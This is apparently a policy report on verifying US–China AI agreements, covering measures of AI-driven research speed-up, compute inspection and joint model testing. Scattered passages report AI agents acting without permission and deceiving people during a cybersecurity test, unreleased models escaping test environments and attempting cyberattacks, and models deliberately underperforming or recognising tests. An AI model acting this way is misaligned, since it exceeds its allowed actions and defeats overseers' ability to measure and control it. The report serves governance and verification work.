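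The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove that knowledge, but reviewers would still often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. American and Chinese experts grading a rival's model would probably disagree at least as often, since they would also have national interests at stake.

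Models are improving at this kind of work too. In October, the top models averaged 65% on Hong and colleagues' test, which is drawn from the work of Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% three weeks later, but that no model fully met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Kinniment and colleagues found similar progress when METR staff judged models' designs for new AI tests.

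AI that fails at open-ended research may still greatly affect the pace of research. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought that AI that could solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate the field, though they expected idea generation to be harder to automate. For example, an agent that cannot choose good research questions could still run many experiments for a person who can. Measuring this effect requires evidence from inside AI companies.

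### Anthropic's three published measurements

Anthropic's September measurements cover the share of its research that AI carries out, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company wants other leading developers to report the same figures.

When measuring AI's share of its research, Anthropic distinguishes work on which AI "collaborates" from work that AI "leads" by making more of the important decisions. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Todd extrapolated the trend and expected Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

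Measuring what percentage of AI research AI does requires a list of research tasks. Epoch AI has drafted one with more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The percentage depends as much on how the tasks are weighted as on which ones are listed. Suppose AI leads fifteen of sixty tasks, and those fifteen take up a tenth of researchers' time. AI's share is 25% if tasks count equally and 10% if they are weighted by time. Neither figure shows who controls the most important decision if that decision, which models to train, is among the other forty-five tasks.

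The oversight measurement covers Anthropic's ability to monitor its agents' actions on company systems and intervene. It is relevant to the risk that a developer loses control, but a rival could not use it to judge how fast the developer is advancing.

Compute allocation shows whether a company is moving chips from one kind of work to another. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible lever for slowing it. A company's total compute is easier to verify than how it is divided, because two experiments can use the same chips for different purposes. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

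### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

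METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

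When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump with no lasting change of pace. A foreign government without access to the unreleased models could easily make that mistake.

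METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck holding back further progress. AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change.

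Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. Because of Anthropic's deletions, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The published index scores are evidence of a speed-up, but its size and cause remain uncertain. Readers have to rely mostly on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure.

Staff surveys would be easier to share, but they are weak evidence. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about Anthropic's twelvefold figure. In May 2026, METR (2026) also found that an Anthropic staff survey provided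 little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic already uses a measured speed-up as a cutoff in its safety policy. The company reaches the cutoff when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly explain the speed-up.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

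METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" the cutoff for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that cutoff.

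All of them accepted Anthropic's definition, and METR had seen the company's private data. They still disagreed, because the best estimate, 1.97, was close to the cutoff of 2, and the uncertainty was many times larger than the gap. Other companies use different thresholds. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its cutoffs for research automation and acceleration as not reached, but that does not show whether Google's research has sped up less than Anthropic's.

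### Which measures could serve as a cutoff between states

Of the evidence a state could offer, a benchmark score would reveal the fewest secrets, since testers need only a working model. The most practical test would be a set of unpublished engineering problems with automatic scoring, since engineering skill can speed up research before models become good at choosing research questions. Open-ended projects graded by experts would add useful evidence, but a cutoff should not depend on two mutually hostile panels agreeing about a paper's quality.

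A benchmark cutoff should also have an expiry date. CORE-Bench stayed useful for fifteen months, so a test that the parties cannot replace within about a year may be useless by the time they need it. They could prepare new problems in advance and require notification when a model solves half of them.

The share of research that AI leads would work better as a figure to declare regularly than as a cutoff. A company could lower its share on paper by having a person approve each of the AI's decisions. To catch this, inspectors would have to read research plans and experiment records, which neither government is likely to show them. A declaration could still be useful, because if spies later found different figures in internal documents, the other side would have evidence of deception.

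A measured speed-up in AI progress is the closest match to the fear that a small lead will suddenly grow, but measuring it requires scores for unreleased models, and the speed-up takes time to show. Ivanov found that the best open models gained about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If that rate doubled, the extra gain after three months would be about three points, roughly the margin of error on a single strong model's score. The difference would be much clearer after a year, but by then the faster country would have gained an extra year of progress at the old rate.

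States could make the measurement less intrusive by not trying to determine whether AI caused the acceleration. Testers would then need only dated scores from comparable tests, without the records that METR used to judge the cause. A government that fears a rival's sudden lead has reason to worry either way, whether the lead comes from AI doing the research or from more chips.

The parties should also set the cutoff in points per year, not as a multiple of each country's past rate. Under a multiple, a slow country that began to catch up could cross the cutoff while a country that had always been fast did not. For example, a rise of more than 20 points in twelve months could trigger a consultation. The parties would still need benchmark results for earlier warning, because the annual figure might confirm an acceleration only after the lead had grown.

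## Checking declarations and running tests jointly

To check a rival government's declared compute figure, inspectors mostly have to find the chips and establish what they were used for. Checking a capability test score would require the two governments to run the test together, on a model that one of them wants to keep secret.

### Where a state could hide training compute

Suppose a state declares that training its largest new model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under an agreed cutoff of 10²⁵, when it took 2 × 10²⁵. The missing 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about a month's work for 10,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. The state could hide this work by leaving it out of the training records, disguising it as other work in a data centre its rival knows about, or doing it in one its rival has not found.

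*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work in much the same way. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place as described, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that there are no large hidden data centres. They must also test whether the declared models meet the agreed rules. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so thorough work on one does not make up for neglecting another.

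*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments probably could after about five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that the rules will have to cover secret military work. But five years is a long time when the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months, so two governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to start with methods that already exist.

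### Counting chips and finding buildings

An inventory would list every large group of AI chips with its owner and location. It would be easiest to keep for new chips, because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later visit random samples to check that the chips are where their owners say. Of these five companies, only the memory maker Micron is based in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two countries would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

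Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

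Inspectors can also look for the buildings that house the chips. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what an observer would see at each site and shows how much training the site could do in a year if its chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

| Size of site, in H100s or equivalent | What an observer would see | Training compute in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large facility that is difficult to conceal | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
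| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A site with 1,000 chips could therefore pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months without looking unusual from above. To pass 10²⁶ in the same time, a state would need about 10,000 chips, and satellites would have a good chance of finding them. The evidence for this comes mainly from one computer program that searches satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, though intelligence agencies may do better.

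A site is harder to find if a state is actively hiding it, for example by generating its own electricity or building underground. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

But hiding a large project also means keeping many people quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, and most of the people who build and maintain the data centres are probably not listed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in private, so that anyone could report a violation without drawing attention. A government could respond by restricting the secret work to a small, closely watched team. Automating AI research would make this easier, so the state closest to achieving it might also have the fewest people who could expose a violation.

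Many of these methods are familiar from arms control. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) relies on inspections, satellite and aerial images, electricity and financial records, a chip registry and whistleblowers. Most of these need no device in or on the chips, so governments could start using them fairly soon. Wasil and colleagues also cover tracking chips' locations and having chips report on their own use, both of which need special hardware.

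An inventory also has a drawback for states that fear preventive sabotage, because it shows the rival where to strike. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is imperfect, since both countries also had missile submarines whose positions they kept secret.

### Checking what the chips did

To check a declared training run, inspectors need its code and data, the number of chips and hours, and snapshots of the model's parameters from different points in the run. They choose some of the stretches between snapshots at random, repeat the training on chips they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same parameters. If a share f of the stretches is false and the inspectors repeat n of them:

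chance of finding at least one false stretch = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the stretches are false, repeating 30 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false stretch. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 26%. Repeating 30 stretches out of 10,000 takes only 0.3% of the original compute.

The repeated training will not match the original exactly, because small differences in how chips round numbers add up. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, and a developer may be able to forge a record that falls within the tolerance. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an open problem. Inspectors must also make sure that the first snapshot contains random numbers and not a model already trained elsewhere.

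The state in the example could pass all these checks. It could declare an early snapshot as the finished model, with an honest record up to that point, and continue the training under another name. To catch this, inspectors would have to account for every chip's time in the data centre. They could put sensors on the power supply and compare the readings with the declared jobs. If the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the jobs take longer than they should, the chips may also be running undeclared jobs.

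This method is least precise in very large data centres, where it matters most. A site with 50,000 H100s has 36 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the sensors leave 10% of them unexplained, those hours are enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.5 times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that process plutonium by the tonne.

Inspectors would learn more from devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware before these devices could tap the fastest connections. Inspectors would learn most if the chips kept signed logs of their own work. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features in 2024. Replacing the nearly four million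 data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost about $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have to trust logs from chips that the other's companies designed.

Each government will worry that the other's sensors could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine the designs, take apart a random sample of the devices and keep the rest off the internet.

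Scher and colleagues would avoid much of this difficulty by stationing inspectors where the chips are and having owners switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for known sites, but they do not examine whether governments would accept it or how the United States and China would check each other. These measures would be disproportionate for an agreement that only requires states to report large training runs.

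| Method | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Available now | Sites below about 10 megawatts and well-hidden larger ones |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spies | Available with little preparation | Projects with a small, loyal staff |
| Inspectors at declared sites | Available if governments grant access | Undeclared sites |
| Tracking new chips | Feasible with the manufacturers' help | Chips already sold |
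| Repeating samples of training | Needs trusted chips and better tests for forgery | Separate runs that nobody declared |
| Power sensors | Need development and large-scale installation | Jobs within the margin of error |
| Taps on connections between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Encrypted data, unless inspectors have the key |
| Logs signed by the chips | Need much more secure chips | Work on chips without this feature |

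### What governments have tested together

Even a correct compute figure does not show what a model can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods therefore treats certifying model test results as a separate goal from locating chips and ruling out large training runs on them.

A network of government AI institutes has some practice at joint testing. It was founded in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member and took no part in the network's three published exercises.

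The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in November 2024. The second looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents. Every member except the United States joined it, although one part used American test software. The United States still hosted a network meeting on evaluation methods in December 2025, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency, promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in later discussions.

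The third exercise studied how to test agents. It was not meant to rank models, and the published reports identify them only by letters. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise's two parts. Singapore led tests of whether agents would assist with fraud or leak private information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Britain led tests of two open models' hacking skills, using public collections of puzzles.

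In Singapore's part, two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people reviewed the grades. The AI graders disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient. Rival states would argue over errors of that size, so they would do better with tasks that a simple program can mark.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Neither the United States nor China would accept Kenya's role. The British-led tests are a better example for rivals, because Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran the models after agreeing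 on common starting settings.

The exercises show that governments can agree on tasks and settings when they have no reason to hide a model or dispute a score. A US–China test with a cutoff would give the two governments reason to do both. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be a much smaller step than testing a model together.

### A procedure for two rivals

A joint test between rivals could follow seven steps. Each gives the parties something to decide and one of them an opportunity to cheat.

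| Step | What the parties decide | How it could fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute tasks | Subjects and each side's share | One side's tasks measure something irrelevant | Models' scores on the two halves hardly agree |
| Calibrate them | Which published models to run, and where | Tasks are broken or too hard to compare models | Skilled people cannot finish a task, or every model fails it |
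| Seal them | Who holds the tasks before the test | A government shows its half to its own laboratory | The secret model does unusually badly on that half |
| Run the test at a secure site | Who owns the chips and who guards the exits | Someone steals the model, or an agent gets out | Unexplained network traffic or missing storage devices |
| Apply agreed elicitation and spending | Tools, number of attempts and budget | The model cannot show its full ability | Success is still rising at the spending limit |
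| Release the agreed result | A score, or only whether the model passed the cutoff | Repeated tests reveal more than the parties agreed | Requests to test again with a slightly different cutoff |
| Retire the tasks | How often to reuse a task | Developers train their models to fail old tasks | Scores on old tasks fall behind scores on new ones |

Both sides calibrate their testing by running the tasks on published models that anyone can download. This shows whether their testers get the same score from the same model, and it exposes faulty tasks, which are common even when friendly states test together. In the network's hacking tests, agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores. A rival could plant such bugs, so a skilled person from each side should complete every task first. If no published model can complete a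 task, this also shows that the task is hard but not impossible.

When the tasks are ready, each side gives the other a digital fingerprint of its half, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the tasks. A government could still show its own tasks to its laboratory, which could then train the model to fail them. Comparing the model's scores on the two halves might expose this. Suppose published models score about 50% on each half, but the secret model scores 75% on the rival's tasks and 40% on its own government's. That gap would be hard to explain innocently, and the parties could agree in advance to count only the score on the rival's half in such cases.

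Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the secure site. The government that wants the result supplies and guards the chips, so it can trust that the test ran properly. The government that owns the model controls the room around the chips and checks everyone and everything that leaves. If only a pass-or-fail result may leave, the testers take out one bit of information, while the parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at eight bits each, take up more than five trillion bits. But seven such results with different cutoffs are enough to work out a score on a 100-point scale, so the agreement also has to limit how many results the testers may take.

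The test site must contain the model as well as protect it from theft. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted without permission during a cybersecurity test and tried to deceive real people, according to Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026). If a Chinese model did this to an American company during a joint test, or an American model did it to a Chinese company, it could look like an attack by the state that owned the model.

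The network's results can also help testers set token limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of puzzles, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. A model that often hits the limit may just be wasting tokens, so testers should check whether success is still rising with token use. UK AISI warns that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit.

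One of the two models also became less accurate when set to give more random answers, while the other hardly changed. Using the same randomness setting for both countries' models could therefore understate one model's abilities. It would be fairer to agree on how testers use practice tasks to find each model's best settings than to fix the settings themselves.

The United States and China could try the whole procedure on a published model before either had to submit a secret one. Neither would risk much, and they would find the procedure's faults while nothing depended on the score. The United States and the Soviet Union did the same in 1988 with their instruments for measuring nuclear tests.

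### What a joint test can miss

A government could submit last year's model for testing and keep its best one at home. This problem didn't arise in the network's hacking tests because both models were open. Checks on compute would help, because inspectors who have verified the record of a large training run can insist on testing the model whose parameters match the last snapshot. The record would have to include post-training. These checks would not help with a model from a hidden site.

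Testers can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using compute to trigger a halt and using broad capability tests only to update the compute limit. That makes sense for a halt, where a missed danger could be catastrophic. If the agreement only requires notification, a test that catches known dangers is still worth having.

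The most informative tasks may be those neither side will share. A realistic test of hacking skill might use a flaw that one government has found in real software, and the other government could learn how to exploit it from a model's solution. Even a list of test subjects reveals what a state fears or can already do. The network used simulated tools and public puzzles, which carry little of this risk but are less realistic. Rivals could use harmless tasks that require similar skills and destroy the records of the attempts after scoring, but they would then learn less about the abilities that worry them most.

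A model may also perform below its ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it recognises the test and behaves differently. UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools, partly because they may make a simulation harder for a model to detect. The security that rivals need makes this realism harder to achieve, because a sealed site with no internet connection and imitation software looks very little like a model's ordinary working environment. Testers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects its behaviour.

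A high score is much stronger evidence than a low one. A model that completes a difficult task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, while one that fails may lack the ability or may be deliberately underperforming.

Testers would have the best chance of noticing a falsely low score by comparing it with other evidence. They would have good reason to ask for another test if a model trained with ten times as much compute as its predecessor scored worse, or if the laboratory relied on the model every day for work that its score suggests it cannot do.

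## Setting the cutoff, revising it and responding to a crossing

A limit on training compute first restricts the country with more chips, because only that country can carry out the largest runs, whereas a limit on capability first restricts the country with the better models. The United States currently leads in both chips and models, so it would probably reach either limit before China, but it would lose a different advantage under each.

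### What each limit would cost the leader

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. The size of the gap depends on American policy and on how many AI chips China can make.

| American policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | US lead in 2030 if it grows strongly |
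|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent American compute through American cloud providers | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

A compute limit on each training run would remove only part of this lead. A country with seven times as many chips could still do seven permitted runs for each one its rival did, conduct more experiments and run more copies of the finished models. It would also keep the benefit of better training methods.

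A capability limit would take away more of the American lead than a compute limit would. Suppose the cutoff is a task horizon of 80 hours, the best American model is at 40 hours, China is six months behind, and horizons double every 105 days. The United States reaches the cutoff after 105 days and China about six months later. The limit holds back only the United States during those six months, and once China reaches the cutoff, the American lead on this measure is gone. The United States therefore has reason to prefer a compute limit, and China a capability limit.

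How much the United States would lose by stopping first depends on how fast China could catch up. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which also published Larsen and colleagues' analysis, puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using American algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in only about six months, and they list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft. A six-month American pause would end the lead by Scher and colleagues' estimate but only reduce it by the AI Futures Project's.

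*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two countries sign an agreement under which China does most of the inspecting. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. The United States would hardly accept such one-sided terms without the threat of war.

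### China's objection to permanent second place

Chinese leaders would accept a limit only if they believed it left them a chance of catching up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any deal on "pacing" (deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development) that leaves it permanently in second place. In an earlier essay, they explained that second place is so frightening because it could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent whose AI had made it militarily unassailable. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to give up the throttling in return for a mutual slowdown.

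Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on the word "permanently". An equal limit on both countries might fix their ranking if American chip controls also lasted, but not on its own. Japan left the naval treaties that had limited it to a smaller fleet, and China would probably view a fixed compute ratio similarly. If the argument is right, chip controls and AI limits should be negotiated together.

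Rhodium Group's figures suggest that the threat is real but may not last. Strict enforcement would widen the compute gap in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. But if China succeeds in making many more chips, the gap falls to fivefold by 2030 even under strict controls, which would give Beijing a reason to wait. Chinese commentators say that more American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times.

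Bessent is less impressed by Chinese chipmaking. AsiaOne reported that he told American television China's chip industry was probably many years behind. He said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it was building that industry. If he is right about the gap, Washington has time to use its leverage. But the low orders suggest that China is already preparing to do without American chips, which makes the threat of losing them less persuasive.

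Goldstein and Salib would offer to relax the controls in exchange for a deal. Many American supporters of tight controls would use them differently. According to Rhodium Group, they think the United States can slow down only if China does too, and they see chip controls as the way to slow China. Anthropic shares this view. An American government that held it would have little left to offer China, because it would need to keep the controls in place to slow down itself.

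American officials have mostly presented their country's lead in AI as something to protect. In May, Bessent said there would probably be no AI talks if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, he spoke of transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Trump was reluctant that month to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres. The talks include no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

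Xi's public position is more open to joint rules but no more specific. He wants the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi also told Trump they must "manage differences". Asia Times found Chinese state media attributing the talks to an American fear of falling behind, the reverse of Bessent's explanation. If each government thinks the other is negotiating from weakness, both will tend to hold out for better terms.

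Some analysts think Washington misjudges how much the United States would lose by slowing down. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) compares current fears to those of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles, and argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that China is racing to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. If these analysts are right, the United States would lose fairly little by accepting a limit. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that such a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust.

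### Red lines from scientists in both countries

Scientists have agreed more easily than governments on what AI should never do. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and endorsed five red lines. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The table pairs each red line with a measure that might stand in for it.

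| No AI system should | Possible measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | AI research benchmarks and tests of self-copying | A company could approve everything in advance |
| Take actions that unduly increase its power | None of the usual proxies | "Unduly" requires judgement |
| Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | Expert-graded tests of weapons knowledge | The best test questions are secret |
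| Carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own | Task horizon on hacking tasks | Armed forces may want this ability |
| Mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | Comparison of test scores with other evidence | Successful deception may leave no evidence |

These red lines are easier to bargain over because they describe harms rather than rank countries. A rule against AI that copies itself without permission does not favour the country with more chips. The scientists also called on governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so they expected numerical thresholds to support the red lines. But neither government has adopted the red lines, and nobody has agreed on the thresholds.

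Recent incidents have already come close to one of the lines. Goldstein and Salib describe unreleased models that broke out of their test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Without an agreed measure of serious harm, a government could call these incidents a crossing or a near miss, whichever suited it.

### Combining two imperfect measures

If negotiators adopt numbers, they can combine a compute cutoff with a capability test, but how they combine them matters a great deal. Suppose that the compute cutoff misses 40% of dangerous systems and flags 30% of harmless ones, that the test misses 20% and flags 20%, and that the two make their mistakes independently. These figures are invented.

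| Rule for acting | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is above its cutoff | 40% | 30% |
| The test score is above its cutoff | 20% | 20% |
| Either is above | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44% |
| Both are above | 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 52% | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |

Suppose the two countries train 100 large models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. If they act when either measure is above its cutoff, they catch about 9 of the dangerous models but raise about 40 false alarms. If they require both, they catch about 5 and raise about 5 false alarms. Acting on either measure is better only if missing a dangerous model is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm. That is probably true if a false alarm leads to a phone call, but it may not be if it leads to an air strike.

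Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to decide which models to test. Under that rule, a model counts as crossing the threshold only if it exceeds the compute cutoff and the test also finds it dangerous. Dangerous models below the cutoff are never tested, so even a perfect test would not catch the 40% that the cutoff misses.

States can reduce the problem by lowering the compute cutoff, since a false alarm at that stage leads only to a test. If a lower cutoff misses 10% of dangerous systems and flags 60% of harmless ones, the combined rule misses 28% and flags 12%. In the example with 100 models, testers would have to examine 63 of them instead of 33. The extra testing is reasonable if each test is quick and easy to arrange, but a joint test between rivals needs a secure site and weeks of work.

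The two measures would probably tend to fail together. A small model distilled from a larger one may look harmless by its compute, and its developer may also have trained it to do badly on the test. In the worst case, the compute cutoff would miss every dangerous system that the test misses. Responding when a system crosses either cutoff would then miss 20% of dangerous systems, the same as using the test alone, and the compute cutoff would add only false alarms. Before relying on a combination, the parties should check published models to see whether the two measures fail on the same ones.

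AI Futures Project would use capability tests to adjust limits on how companies use compute, rather than as an alarm. For example, companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Testers would track the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and the government would adjust the percentages if capabilities rose too fast. A faulty test result would make the rule somewhat too strict or too loose, which is easier to correct than a false accusation.

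The proposal is for American companies. AI Futures Project expects the two governments to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than Washington would have choosing them alone. It thinks auditors could detect deliberate underperformance, but only with more access than a foreign government would usually get.

### Leaving room for progress between tests

Even an accurate test goes out of date, because developers keep improving their models until the next one. The unseen growth depends on the gap between tests and the time a horizon takes to double:

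growth = 2^(days between tests ÷ doubling time in days)

If testers measure the horizon every six months and it doubles every 105 days, close to the recent pace, it can grow 3.3-fold between tests. The best model could score just below a cutoff in January and more than three times the cutoff by July without anyone breaking a rule.

The cutoff therefore has to be lower than the level the states fear. Suppose they fear a horizon of 320 hours, or eight working weeks. They also need time to get results and respond, so the formula should include those days too.

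| Time between tests | Time to get results | Time to respond | Possible growth | Cutoff that still gives warning of 320 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | 3.3-fold | 96 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | None | 5.0-fold | 64 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | 7.4-fold | 43 hours |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 2.2-fold | 145 hours |

With slow tests and a slow response, the cutoff is about 43 hours, roughly the level the best models have already reached. If two governments adopted it, it would trigger an alarm immediately. Monthly tests would let them set the cutoff more than three times as high, so frequent testing should suit a leading state that wants to keep developing its models.

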